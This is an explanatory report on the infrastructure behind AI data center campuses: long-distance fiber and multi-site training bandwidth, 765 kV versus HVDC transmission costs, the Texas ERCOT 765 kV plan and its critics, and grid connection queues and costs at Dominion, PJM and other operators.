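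Other parts of building the link take longer than digging. POTs and PANs reports that a crew of three can bury about 1,000 feet of fiber a day or hang 1,800 feet on poles. At the burial rate, ten crews would bury 500 km in about 164 working days, or eight months.

Permits and contracts take longer. At a 2025 conference covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Earth, Ether, Fire and Water*, industry speakers said that fiber to a data center took 2 to 2.5 years within a metropolitan area and could take 3 to 5 years on rural routes of hundreds of miles. ISE Magazine puts the average permitting delay at about 20 percent of the schedule, and the worst at 18 months. A long rural route can take longer to build than the data center it serves, and at five years it would take at least as long as many new power lines.

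Zayo, which builds and leases long-distance fiber, is adding 8,000 route miles in the United States. About 3,000 miles are on new routes and the rest reinforce existing ones. NVIDIA is the main customer. The first routes should open in 2027 and the last by 2030, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster’ customer*. Zayo has to get through hundreds of municipalities to build them.

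A fiber company may not want to build to a developer's site. The chief financial officer of Lumen, another large fiber company, told Fierce Network that "the economics stink" on new long-distance routes, although Lumen is building one from Seattle to Minneapolis with a partner that shares the cost. Zayo expects a good return because it is building along corridors where it expects several data centers. A single campus far from these corridors may have to pay for the whole route.

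### Training across several sites

A training run on one campus needs only a modest link. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 2 trillion parameters, on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. At 5 bytes per token, that is 150 terabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit business connection could deliver in a day and a half. The same connection could send out the finished model in about an hour. Video training data would need a larger link, but the company could start copying it months in advance.

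Splitting one training run among several campuses is very different, because the sites have to keep their copies of the model identical. At each step, every site processes its share of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to adjust that parameter. The sites then exchange and add up their gradients, update the model, and start the next step. In the method Epoch AI describes, each link carries about one model's worth of data at every step.

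Epoch AI worked this out for a 10 GW run split among 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800 km ring of fiber:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Each step takes about 5 seconds of computing.
2. The exchange may add no more than 5 percent to the training time, so it has to finish within 250 ms.
3. Light takes 24 ms to travel the length of the ring, which leaves most of the 250 ms for sending data.
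4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1,150 terabits. Sending them in about 190 ms takes a 6,000 Tbps link in each direction.

That is nearly 2,000 times the middle estimate for a text campus, and it needs about 120 fiber pairs. Smaller models need proportionally less bandwidth. With the same 190 ms, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need about 170 Tbps, or four pairs, and a 340-billion-parameter model would need one pair.

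Epoch AI estimates that the link would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the cable and $120 million for network switches. This is probably too low because it leaves out amplifiers and long-distance transceivers, the devices that send and receive each channel. Epoch AI puts amplifiers at only $500 to $1,000 per km, even though each of the 120 fiber pairs would need its own. The ring would also need about 345,000 transceivers, which would cost $1.7 billion at an illustrative price of $5,000 each, four times Epoch AI's whole estimate. The total would still be under 1 percent of the $240 billion cost of the buildings and AI servers, so Epoch AI's main conclusion that the network is affordable holds.

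Companies have done this at shorter distances and smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings and that NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away. Microsoft plans to link large AI data centers in different regions for training, and NVIDIA now sells networking equipment for joining data centers hundreds of kilometers apart.

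Even with enough fiber, a split run is harder to manage and has more links that can fail. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for one, and to split runs mainly at scales above 10 GW. Much of the computing behind a new model goes into generating practice data and testing answers, which separate sites can do with far less communication.

Ordinary internet connections are a poor substitute for dedicated fiber. A home connection uploads at about 60 million bits per second, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, sending the gradients of a 340-billion-parameter model once would take about 25 hours. Compression and less frequent exchanges help. Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that such projects will gather enough chips this decade to match the leading companies.

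### Energy used to move a gigabyte

Thunder Said Energy's *Energy intensity of fiber optic cables*, from before 2025, estimates that moving one gigabyte (GB) through the fixed internet takes 40 watt-hours (Wh). The estimate assumes an 800 km trip through 20 pieces of network equipment, which averages 0.05 Wh per GB per km. At 40 Wh per GB, moving the 400 GB a second that the text campus sends would take 58 MW, equal to nearly 6 percent of the campus's own power.

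That greatly overstates the effect of moving the campus farther away. The average includes short local connections, which use a lot of power for the traffic they carry and which users need wherever the data center is. Thunder Said Energy estimates that long-distance links use 10 to 100 times less energy per gigabyte than short ones. On that basis, an extra 2,000 km would use 1 to 10 Wh per GB, or about 1.4 to 14 MW for the campus.

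Estimates differ so much partly because they count different equipment, and partly because they divide a nearly constant amount of power by very different amounts of traffic. Lasers, amplifiers and switches run whether or not they have data to carry. Thunder Said Energy calculates that the light itself accounts for only 0.05 percent of the network's electricity. If the equipment on a long route draws 50 kilowatts, it uses 0.035 Wh per GB when carrying 3.2 Tbps and 0.35 Wh per GB when carrying a tenth of that traffic. Sending more data over a link that is already running therefore uses almost no extra electricity until the traffic exceeds the equipment's capacity.

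### How the link goes wrong

Relying on one route is the most damaging mistake. If an excavator cuts the only cable, an inference campus cannot serve users even though its power and chips still work. Spread over five years, the $24 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus is about $13 million a day, so a second 500 km route pays for itself if it prevents a little over two days of outage. The two cables need separate paths all the way, because one accident can cut both if they share a trench or a bridge. Each must also be able to carry all the traffic alone, which is easy when the campus uses only a few percent of a fiber pair's capacity. A backup route 500 km longer than the main one adds about 5 ms to the round trip.

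A developer can also secure power at a site and discover too late that there is no fiber nearby. Data Center Frontier warns that this is becoming more common as companies choose sites for their electricity first. A 100 km connection to the nearest route would cost only about $6 million, but permits could delay it by years. Even a nearby cable may not help if its owner has no spare strands to lease. The developer should therefore ask cable owners about capacity and apply for permits while it is still negotiating for power. If the fiber will be late, the campus can start with training, which can run for months on a small leased connection.

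A link sized for text may also be too small if the campus takes on other kinds of work. A company that leases a few channels, enough for 3.2 Tbps, would need more than 30 times that capacity to use the whole campus for answering questions about uploaded video, and over 150 times to use it for analyzing live camera video. A campus is unlikely to do only one kind of work, but using even a tenth of its power for live cameras would bring in 50 Tbps. Spare strands are a cheap way to prepare for such changes. Adding ten pairs to a cable costs about $570 per km, or 1 percent of the cost of burying it, while digging again later costs nearly as much as the first dig. Zayo told Fierce Network that it installs at least 1,728 strands on popular routes, along with empty conduits that it can fill later. A company that leases can ask for whole pairs instead of channels, or for an option on more strands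 at an agreed price.

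## Pricing the transmission line

A campus near its users needs little new fiber, but it may need a new high-voltage line to bring in its power. On a long route in the United States, the choice is usually between a 765 kV (765,000-volt) line and a high-voltage direct current (HVDC) line. The 765 kV line carries alternating current, which changes direction 120 times a second and matches the rest of the grid. The HVDC line carries a steady one-way current, so it needs a converter station at each end to connect to the grid. Tackett (2025) compared the limits and costs of both in *Discussion of Legacy, 765 kV and HVDC Bulk Transmission*, a presentation for an engineering course at Iowa State University.

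### Losses

High voltage cuts losses because it reduces the current. An alternating-current circuit has three sets of wires, so its loss is

loss = 3 × current² × resistance

Tackett calculated the losses from sending 5,000 MW over 100 miles. Two 765 kV circuits would each carry 1,889 amperes through a resistance of 2.16 ohms and lose 23 MW, for a total of 46 MW, or 0.9 percent of the power. Twelve circuits at 345 kV, the highest voltage now in use on the main Texas grid, would lose 81 MW.

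A one-gigawatt campus would load a single 765 kV circuit much more lightly. By the same formula, the line would lose about 3.7 MW per 100 miles, or 11 MW over 300 miles. At an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), that is under $5 million a year. Corona, the energy that very high-voltage wires leak into the surrounding air, adds a little to the total. Sending the campus's text the same distance over fiber would take 0.3 to 3.4 MW, so moving electricity uses more energy than moving data, but both amounts are small.

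### Why a longer line carries less

Every line has a thermal limit, the load at which its wires overheat and sag. For Tackett's 765 kV design, it is about 6,600 MW at any length. On alternating-current lines longer than about 60 miles, another, lower limit restricts the load.

The voltage on such a line rises and falls as a wave, and power flows because the wave at the sending end runs slightly ahead of the wave at the receiving end. The power is approximately

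power = sending voltage × receiving voltage × sin δ ÷ X

Here δ is the angle by which one wave leads the other, and X is the line's reactance, the opposition to current caused by the changing magnetic field around the wires. Each extra mile adds reactance, so the angle has to widen to send the same power down a longer line. At 90 degrees the sine reaches its maximum of 1 and the line can carry no more. If operators try to push it further, the two ends fall out of step. Planners therefore stop at about 44.5 degrees, which leaves a margin of 30 percent. On lines up to about 200 miles long, they usually reach another limit first, a 5 percent drop in voltage from one end to the other.

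Tackett's 765 kV line can safely carry about 3,200 MW over 200 miles and about 2,400 MW over 300 miles. Doubling the length doubles the reactance, so over 600 miles the safe load falls by roughly half again, to 1,200 MW, which is less than a fifth of what the wires could carry without overheating.

Because direct current does not alternate, its magnetic field stays constant and there are no waves to keep in step. Reactance has no effect, so only resistance limits the flow. The 3,000 MW HVDC line in the comparison keeps its full capacity for about 980 miles. Beyond that, the voltage drop along the wires limits how much power it can carry.

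### 765 kV and HVDC at 300 and 600 miles

Tackett estimates that, in 2023 dollars, a 765 kV line costs $62.6 million plus $5.0 million per mile, and a 3,000 MW HVDC line costs $1,658 million plus $2.7 million per mile. The large fixed cost of HVDC comes from the converter stations. At 300 miles, the 765 kV line costs about $1.56 billion.

| Line | Total cost | Safe capacity | Cost per MW carried |
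|---|---|---|---|
| 765 kV, 300 miles | $1.56 billion | 2,435 MW | $640,000 |
| HVDC, 300 miles | $2.47 billion | 3,000 MW | $820,000 |
| 765 kV, 600 miles | $3.06 billion | about 1,220 MW | $2.5 million |
| HVDC, 600 miles | $3.28 billion | 3,000 MW | $1.1 million |

If the safe capacity of the 765 kV line keeps falling in proportion to its length, HVDC becomes cheaper per megawatt at about 350 miles. Tackett gives a range of 250 to 400 miles.

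An HVDC line costs more in total than a 765 kV line until the distance reaches about 690 miles. A company that needs 1,000 MW for one campus and has nobody to share the line with would therefore still pay less for 765 kV at 600 miles. HVDC's lower cost per megawatt helps only if someone uses the extra capacity.

HVDC suits a steady load supplied by a single distant source. Utilities built long HVDC lines from power plants beside remote coal mines because that cost less than hauling the coal, and the plants ran for enough hours to spread the cost of the converters. An AI campus that runs around the clock would use a line in much the same way. A 765 kV AC line fits more easily into a grid with many plants and customers, because its power flow adjusts automatically when supply or demand changes. A builder can also keep both options open by running a line at 765 kV AC at first and adding converters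 later.

Real lines can cost much more than these estimates. Texas regulators approved two 765 kV lines in August 2026 that run 424.2 miles and will cost nearly $3.95 billion, according to WBAP's *Texas Regulators Approve 424 Miles Of Power Lines Despite Calls To Wait* (2026). That is about $9.3 million per mile, compared with Tackett's $5.0 million. Inflation since 2023 explains part of the gap, and the Texas total may include substations. Tackett's figures are more useful for comparing technologies than for setting a budget.

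### The line beside the fiber

Kumar's estimate that fiber costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as a power line is based on two wide ranges. Fiber is also cheaper in the American figures.

| Link | Cost per km |
|---|---|
| Fiber, on land or under the sea (Kumar) | €14,000–43,000 |
| High-voltage alternating-current line (Kumar) | €300,000–2,000,000 |
| Buried fiber, US median in 2025 | $59,000 |
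| 765 kV line (Tackett) | $3.1 million |
| 765 kV lines approved in Texas | $5.8 million |

A power line costs 7 to 143 times as much as fiber, depending on which ends of Kumar's ranges are compared. On the American figures, a 765 kV line costs 53 to 98 times as much per kilometer as buried fiber. Kumar counts only construction costs, and adds that power lines also cost more to maintain and lose more energy.

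The ratio is correct but overstates what a company saves by building near the power. A campus needs two separate fiber routes for safety, which over 300 miles would cost about $57 million, a 27th of the price of the 765 kV line. But a one-gigawatt campus would use only 41 percent of the line's 2,435 MW capacity. Other customers would use the rest, and would keep using the line for decades after the first generation of chips had worn out. Based on the capacity it uses, the campus's share of the cost is about $640 million, or 11 times the cost of the fiber.

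The buildings and AI servers for a one-gigawatt campus cost $24 billion. The campus's share of the transmission line adds 2.7 percent to that, and the fiber adds 0.24 percent. Choosing fiber over the line therefore saves about 2.4 percent of the initial cost, and a few months' difference in opening date could outweigh that saving.

Bennett (2026) estimates in *An Economic Assessment of the 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan* that interest, the owner's profit, maintenance and taxes bring the lifetime cost of a line in Texas to roughly three times its construction cost. But customers pay that bill over several decades, and the company would replace its servers several times in that period.

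### The Texas plan

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, is planning the first 765 kV lines on its system. Three of them would carry power from Central Texas to the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region in the west. In 2023 the legislature ordered a reliability plan for the region. Oil and gas producers had pressed for it, partly because they had faced long waits for grid connections. Data centers then added to the forecast, and ERCOT's *Reliability Plan For The Permian Basin Region* (2024) listed about 12 GW of expected demand from oil and gas in 2030 and another 12 GW from other users, including data centers.

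ERCOT drew up two statewide plans, one using 765 kV lines and the other only 345 kV. In a December summary, ERCOT (2025) put the 765 kV plan at $32.99 billion and the 345 kV plan at $30.75 billion. The 345 kV plan involves rebuilding 1,400 more miles of existing line, and crews would need costly workarounds to keep the power on during the work. Including the cost of those workarounds reduces the difference to $1.35 billion. The 765 kV plan needs about 400 more miles of new right-of-way, but each line carries more power. Rickerson (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, told a state senate committee that over distances of more than 100 miles, one 765 kV line on a strip 200 feet wide can replace 345 kV lines on five strips totaling 750 feet.

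ERCOT also estimated that the 765 kV plan would save consumers $230 million more a year in energy costs than the 345 kV plan, but the saving depends on the year. In ERCOT's results, which appear in a table published by the Texas Energy Buyers Alliance (2025), a group of large electricity customers, consumers pay $136 million more under the 765 kV plan in 2034 and $229 million less in 2039. A steady saving of $230 million a year would repay the extra $1.35 billion in about six years, and owners recover the cost of lines over 30 to 40 years.

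The $33 billion covers much more than the lines into the Permian Basin. Bennett divides it into $17.2 billion for 765 kV lines across the state, $4.7 billion for local upgrades in the Permian, and $11 billion for upgrades elsewhere. The three Permian lines account for about $9 billion, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *West Texas 765-kV Transmission* (2026).

#### Carrying power to where the fuel is

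The Texas Public Policy Foundation, the conservative think tank where Bennett works, is the main critic of the plan. It asks why Texas should generate electricity elsewhere and carry it to the Permian Basin, which produces enormous amounts of natural gas. Texas Scorecard's *Study Raises Alarm Over Bureaucratic Overreach in 765-kV Transmission Lines* reported that critics had compared the lines to "hauling water to the ocean."

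In its study for the Permian plan, ERCOT counted on just under 4 GW of gas plants in West Texas in 2030, while Energy Ventures Analysis, a consultancy that modeled the grid for the foundation, expected 7.4 GW. Bennett concludes that adding 4 to 5 GW of gas plants in West Texas, and moving some planned generation in other regions, could remove the need for the 765 kV lines. In the consultancy's middle scenario, Texas's spending on new plants and lines would average $29.0 billion a year with the 765 kV lines and $29.1 billion without them. Energy would cost about $2 billion more a year with the lines, but Bennett says this gap is within the model's margin of error.

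Bennett also thinks ERCOT overestimated demand. It used an S&P Global forecast, commissioned by six oil and gas companies, of 12.7 GW from Permian oil and gas production by 2035. A University of Texas study commissioned by ERCOT estimated 5.7 GW in its base case and 9.6 GW if producers switched almost entirely to electricity. Bennett concedes that data center forecasts have since grown enough to outweigh this objection, and he now objects to how the cost is shared. Texas spreads the cost of transmission across all customers, and he estimates the full plan's lifetime cost at nearly $100 billion. *Testimony of Brent Bennett, Ph.D* (2026) estimates that an average household would pay more than $150 a year, and asks regulators to wait until after the legislature's 2027 session.

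The case is weakest on who would build the gas plants. Texas has a competitive power market, so regulators cannot order a company to put a plant in a particular place, as Bennett acknowledges. The consultancy's model also assumes that the shortage of gas-plant equipment will ease within a few years. If it does not, West Texas could end up with neither the plants nor the lines. The near-tie on cost does not settle the matter either. *Texas Energy Organizations Memo to TX State Leaders* (2026), from oil and gas groups whose members own much of the fuel, cites it in support of the lines and argues that West Texas needs more transmission now.

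#### The replies from ERCOT and Google

ERCOT answered the point about gas plants in a letter to a state legislator, *Permian Basin Reliability Plan and 765 kV Transmission Facilities* (2026). Its latest statewide studies already include 17 planned gas units at six sites in the west. ERCOT expects the Permian's electrical load to grow as large as that of Houston or Dallas–Fort Worth, and says regions that size need strong links to the rest of the grid even when they have many plants of their own. It thinks more gas plants would change some of the plan but would not remove the need for the lines. It has not tested the foundation's alternative directly, and says it would need a new study to know the full effect.

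According to the letter, the immediate danger is a night with high demand and little wind. The region would then depend on a few gas plants and the existing lines, and ERCOT might have to cut off some customers to avoid damaging those lines. Bennett describes the same problem and blames it on too much wind and solar. He told the senators that the west has almost ten times as much wind, solar and battery capacity as gas capacity.

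ERCOT also found that it would need all the 765 kV lines by 2030 whether statewide peak demand reached 150 GW or only 125 GW. But its newest forecast is about 110 GW in 2032, not counting the large customers whose connection requests it is now studying as a batch. The case for the full set of lines therefore depends on how many of those customers build.

Google and the Texas Energy Buyers Alliance commissioned a separate study from Siemens PTI, a power-engineering consultancy. It assumed lower demand than either ERCOT case, 109 GW in 2034 and 115 GW in 2039, and still favored 765 kV over 345 kV:

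| Result for 2039 | 765 kV plan | 345 kV plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating power | $16.0 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Cost of energy to consumers | $15.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Congestion charges | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Wind power wasted for lack of line capacity | 3.1% | 7.4% |

These savings are several times larger than ERCOT's. Google has an interest in the result, since it is investing in Texas and the lines would give large customers access to cheap wind and solar power. The study is good evidence against the 345 kV plan, but it does not rebut the foundation's argument, because Siemens did not model a Texas with more gas plants near demand and no new cross-state lines.

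The 765 kV lines would bring power into the Permian on still nights and carry wind and solar power out on windy days, so "hauling water to the ocean" is only half right. Siemens calculated that the plan would raise the amount of power West Texas can safely send east by a third. It expected 63 percent of the growth in peak demand between 2026 and 2034 to come from the regions around Dallas, Austin, San Antonio and Houston, and only about 13 percent from the Permian.

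The Public Utility Commission sided with ERCOT and approved the first two lines on August 28 after hours of testimony (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *PUC approves two statewide transmission lines*). It had three more to decide on in September, according to *Texas to consider approving more transmission infrastructure* (2026).

A region can be rich in fuel but short of electricity, as the Permian is. A campus that connects to the grid there without bringing its own generation adds to the need for imported power.

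### Congestion and locational prices

When a transmission line is full, the grid operator has to turn down cheaper power plants on one side and run more expensive ones on the other. The extra expense is called the congestion cost. The consultancy GridStrategies estimated it at $12 billion across the United States in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), a draft published for comment in July.

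In most organized American power markets, the operator calculates a wholesale price for each of many points on the grid. This locational price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at that point. Suppose wind farms at one end of a line can supply power for $20 per MWh, and the cheapest spare gas plant in the city at the other end costs $50. While the line has room, one more megawatt-hour costs $20 at both ends, ignoring losses. Once the line is full, one more megawatt-hour still costs $20 near the wind farms but $50 in the city. The $30 difference is the value of moving one more megawatt-hour across the line.

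A persistently low price means that more power is available in an area than the lines can carry away, so a new campus there would use electricity that might otherwise be wasted. Building where the price is high would make the shortage worse. Price differences between places can be large. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared prices at 65 pairs of points from 2012 to 2023, and the Department of Energy reports that prices in New York City and the rest of New York State differed by an average of $17 to $18 per MWh. A one-gigawatt campus running all year uses 8.76 million MWh, so if the city were always the more expensive side, building outside it would save about $150 million a year.

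The map is less reliable than it looks, partly because each end of a link is sometimes the cheaper one. In the laboratory's analysis, a typical link would have captured only about 60 to 80 percent of its value if power could flow in just one direction. The average also hides the worst hours. Most congestion cost falls in 5 percent of hours, which add up to about 18 days a year, often during cold weather or when forecasts turn out wrong. West Texas can have plenty of cheap power on average and still run short on a windless night.

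New lines also shrink the discount. In the Siemens study, projected average prices in 2039 range from about $15 to $52 per MWh across Texas with the 345 kV plan, but only from $23 to $41 with the 765 kV plan. The most a one-gigawatt campus could save by choosing the cheapest point over the most expensive therefore falls from about $320 million a year to $160 million. A large campus can also shrink the discount by itself, because it uses up the surplus power that made the site cheap.

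#### Where the signal is missing

Much of the southeastern United States has no organized electricity market and no public locational prices. Utilities there publish how much room is left on their lines and accept or refuse requests to use it. A planner whose request is refused learns that the line is full, but not how much extra capacity would be worth. The Department of Energy had to use models to estimate the price difference, which averaged about $10 per MWh on links between the Southeast and its neighbors.

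Germany and Great Britain have wholesale power markets, but each sets a single national price. Kumar names north–south bottlenecks in both countries. A data center in southern Germany still pays the same wholesale price as one beside the wind farms in the north, and the grid companies pay power plants to raise or lower their output until the lines can carry the flows. Customers pay for this congestion through grid charges, which do not indicate where a company should build.

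Transmission charges can hide the same information. Texas shares the cost of transmission among all customers, so a campus does not pay more for being far from its power supply, apart from any charge for network upgrades at its own connection. Bennett thinks data centers care more about getting onto the grid than about these costs. Planners in such places have to look for physical signs of congestion instead, such as refused requests, wasted wind power and the grid company's list of overloaded lines.

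### How long a line takes

In Texas, a single state commission can approve a route from end to end. Even so, by Bennett's dates, the state's two large transmission programs took or will take about eight years from legislation to completion. That is the top of the four-to-eight-year range that Qu and colleagues give. The earlier program brought wind power from West Texas to the cities in the east.

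| Step | Wind lines, 345 kV | 765 kV plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | June 2005 | June 2023 |
| Commission approves the plan | October 2008 | April 2025, for the Permian lines |
| Permit cases begin | January 2009 | December 2025 |
| Permits granted | By 2011 | First two lines in August 2026 |
| Lines finished | By early 2014 | Expected in 2031 |

Planning and permits took more than half the time for the wind lines, and construction after the last permits took about three years. The commission normally has 360 days to decide on a permit, but only 180 if ERCOT considers the line critical to reliability. The wind lines also cost 40 percent more than their original budget of $4.9 billion. A similar overrun would raise the cost of the present plan from $33 billion to $46 billion.

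Lines that cross state borders face more obstacles. The Department of Energy lists separate federal, state and local permits, public opposition, and disputes over which customers should pay. American companies put about 3,400 miles of new, upgraded or rebuilt line at 500 kV or above into service between 2016 and 2024, less than 400 miles a year.

Upgrading an existing line avoids a new route but can be slow. Crews work fastest when they can switch the line off for one long outage. ERCOT says it can no longer allow that in West Texas, because customers need the lines every day. Crews there have to work during daily outages or on live wires, which takes longer.

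A data center takes much less time to build than a transmission line. If construction takes two years, a campus started in West Texas in early 2027 could be ready by early 2029, about two years before the 765 kV lines are due. Until those lines are finished, the campus would have to stay within the capacity of the existing lines, use less power on windless nights, or have its own power plant.

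## Getting a grid connection: studies, charges and waiting time

In most of the United States, a developer who wants power for a data center campus applies to the local utility, which a state regulator oversees. A company that wants to connect a power plant applies to the regional grid operator, under federal rules. Engineers studying a plant check whether the lines can carry its output away. For a campus, they check whether the lines can bring in enough power on the hottest and coldest days of the year, even with one line or transformer out of service.

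PJM Interconnection runs the largest American grid, which covers all or part of thirteen states and includes Northern Virginia. Proposed power plants go through its connection queue in groups. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) reports that more than 55 GW of proposed plants had finished the process by June 2026 and another 220 GW had just entered it. Thomas, who heads a trade group of plant owners, argues that the developers now need contracts with data centers and more transmission. PJM has no such queue for power users. Instead, utilities report the large loads they expect, and PJM adds them to its forecast once a year (PJM, 2026).

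A data center campus can pass its own utility's connection studies and still face a regional shortage of generation, because developers have not built the power plants that cleared the separate queue for generators.

### A large request from application to switch-on

Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of Northern Virginia's data centers, has the longest experience with their requests for grid connections. Blackwell (2026), who runs Dominion's data center business, described the steps for getting a connection in a letter to PJM.

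To apply, the developer first secures the land and submits an engineered site plan. It then signs an engineering letter of authorization and pays a $250,000 deposit, which is less than a dollar per kilowatt for a 300 MW campus. According to States Newsroom's *New state law mandates review of Dominion’s load forecasting* (2026), requests above 100 MW also join a queue at Dominion's transmission business, which takes about ten requests at a time and caps each project at 300 MW, less than a third of the size of a one-gigawatt campus.

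The **engineering study** usually takes 9 to 12 months. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid, remove lines and transformers one at a time, and check whether any wires overheat or voltages fall too far. The developer receives a list of the equipment needed, a cost estimate and a date for power, and can still withdraw. The results depend on assumptions about the requests ahead in the queue, so they can become outdated if a large one is withdrawn.

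Designing any network upgrades that the study calls for can take longer than the study itself. In December 2023, Dominion Energy presented the need for a new substation for a data center in Stafford County. It presented its solution 22 months later, in October 2025, according to its *Dominion Local Plan* (2026). The customer had asked for power by July 2027.

After the study, the developer has 90 days to request a construction letter of authorization and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. Signing reserves capacity, but if the project falls through, the developer is liable for whatever Dominion has spent.

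In the construction stage, the developer pays deposits on transformers and other equipment with long delivery times. Dominion refunds the deposits when the power comes on, typically three years after the order. Crews also have to switch off existing lines to connect new ones, and the grid has to run without those existing lines in the meantime. Ghosh (2026), a Dominion engineer, says in *Large Load Forecasting for Operational Outage Scheduling* that the margin between load and capacity is narrowing, especially in spring and fall, when utilities do much of this work. The largest data centers draw almost the same power day and night in every season, so they leave few periods of low demand for outages.

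Before Dominion installs a meter, the customer signs an electric service agreement that sets the contracted capacity and the collateral. The campus's power demand then grows gradually. Dominion expected the Stafford site to draw 26 MW in its first summer and about 214 MW in 2029.

The study, the signing periods and the equipment order take a total of 3.75 to 4.5 years. This excludes time in the queue and any extra time for upgrades that take longer than the transformer delivery.

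Operating rules can now cause problems even after a data center is connected. On July 22, 2026, a routine transmission fault caused data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators at once. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history and said it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM has asked federal regulators to approve rules requiring large computing loads to stay connected through brief disturbances. A developer would do well to specify this capability before ordering power equipment.

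### Current waits and request volumes

Dominion Energy used to connect a large customer in three to four years. In 2024 it added one to three years to that wait (Axios, 2024), bringing the total to as much as seven years for data centers above 100 MW (Bloomberg, 2024). In October 2025 it presented a 300 MW data center complex in Prince William County that it expected to connect in December 2031, more than six years later (Dominion Energy, 2025).

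In February 2026, Dominion told its regulator that it had large connection requests totaling about 70 GW, nearly three times its record peak of 24.7 GW (JoJack 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). About 25 GW had connection dates through 2031, and the other 45 GW had none. Dominion typically receives ten new requests a month, which add 2 to 3 GW.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the regulator that the queue could take up to 15 years to clear. The group has an interest in making the process look slow, but the backlog is still concerning. A batch of ten requests at the 300 MW cap covers 3 GW, so the undated requests would fill 15 batches. New requests arrive at close to a batch a month, so the backlog will grow unless Dominion studies requests at that rate or many of them drop out.

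In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had about 63 GW of large-load requests at the end of 2024 and more than 200 GW by November 2025, most of them from data centers. Even after ERCOT finishes its batch study, the largest campuses in West Texas may have to wait for the 765 kV lines.

| Place | Requests from large users | Date of count | What a new applicant faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, Virginia | 70 GW | February 2026 | Up to 7 years by the 2024 estimate; no date yet for 45 GW |
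| Texas | Over 200 GW | November 2025 | A batch study, then any upgrades it calls for |
| Great Britain | 125 GW | June 2025 | A queue almost three times the size of national peak demand |
| Ireland | No comparable total | December 2025 | No new connections in the Dublin area before about 2028; elsewhere, conditions on supply |

The British figure comes from the energy regulator Ofgem, which counted only 41 GW seven months earlier. In Ireland, data centers used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024. Under a December 2025 policy, the Irish regulator allows new data centers to connect if they provide generation or storage on site or nearby to match their demand.

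### Why the totals overstate demand

A connection request costs little, and a developer who doesn't know which utility will be quickest has good reason to apply to several. Some applicants own land but have no tenant. Google told Virginia's regulator that speculative and duplicate requests would distort forecasts and probably raise costs for everyone without stronger tools to weed them out.

Developers drop many connection requests when requests become expensive. Data center requests to AEP Ohio, a utility whose territory includes the data centers around Columbus, fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW soon after the state approved a tariff with long minimum payments in July 2025.

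Even a real project uses less than it reserves. Dominion had 47 GW under contract in July 2025:

- 9.8 GW of electric service agreements, for sites already connected
- 7.1 GW of construction letters
- 30.1 GW of engineering letters, which commit the customer to nothing beyond the study

Dominion forecasts only 16.6 GW of data center demand in 2046. Demand peaked at 4 GW in 2025, or 41 percent of the capacity in the service agreements. Growth has also been small compared with the queue. According to Dominion's slides *Data Center Forecasting*, billed data center demand rose from 462 MW in 2013 to 3,514 MW in 2024, about 20 percent a year. It grew by 331 MW in 2024, roughly the size of one large new request.

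Grid operators count only part of the data center demand that utilities report to them. PJM (2025) counts a project's demand in its capacity market, which pays power plants to be available in future years, only if the customer has signed a service or construction contract. It assumes that a project takes at least 36 months from first power to reach full demand, and that it uses 70 percent of its final capacity unless the utility can support a higher figure. By default, a one-gigawatt request therefore counts as 700 MW, reached after at least three years. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT counted only 49.8 percent of the power that data centers requested, because earlier data centers had used that share of their requests.

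The discounts can still be too small. PJM planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply for data centers, but analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that the amount could fall to 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM has hired a consultancy to check its latest forecast and now requires utilities to ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere.

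Data center demand is growing, even though the queue includes weak projects. PJM expects data centers to add up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030 (PJM's *Planning*), and *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Dominion's contracted capacity grew by more than 5 GW in the first half of 2026. The weak projects still delay a site planner, because the utility has to study them before the planner's project moves up.

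### What a connection costs and who pays

A campus is the only user of its own substation and short lines, but it shares any network upgrades with other customers. Utilities rarely publish what either costs for individual campuses, so the best figures per kilowatt are for power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2023 that connection costs in PJM averaged $84 per kilowatt for plants that had recently finished their studies, $240 for those still in the queue and $599 for those that withdrew.

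If a one-gigawatt campus faced the same costs, it would pay between $84 million and $599 million, or 0.35 to 2.5 percent of the $24 billion for its buildings and AI servers. The comparison is rough, because a campus sits in a different part of the grid from most plants and strains it at different hours. But it suggests that connection costs would rarely decide where an AI company builds, and that the connection date the utility offers matters more.

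Who pays for a grid connection depends on the state. Power plants generally pay in advance for the network upgrades they need. The rules for large users have been looser, and in many places utilities have spread the cost of new lines across all their customers' rates. On July 31, 2026, Virginia's regulator ordered Dominion to charge new large users for lines and substations built only for them, and gave the utility 90 days to file the policy (TechInformed). The regulator has not decided who should pay for upgrades to the wider network.

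#### Minimum payments

If a utility builds for 300 MW and the campus draws only 100 MW, or closes after five years, other customers can end up paying for the unused capacity. Regulators have responded with tariffs that require large users to pay for a minimum share of the capacity they reserved, whether or not they use it.

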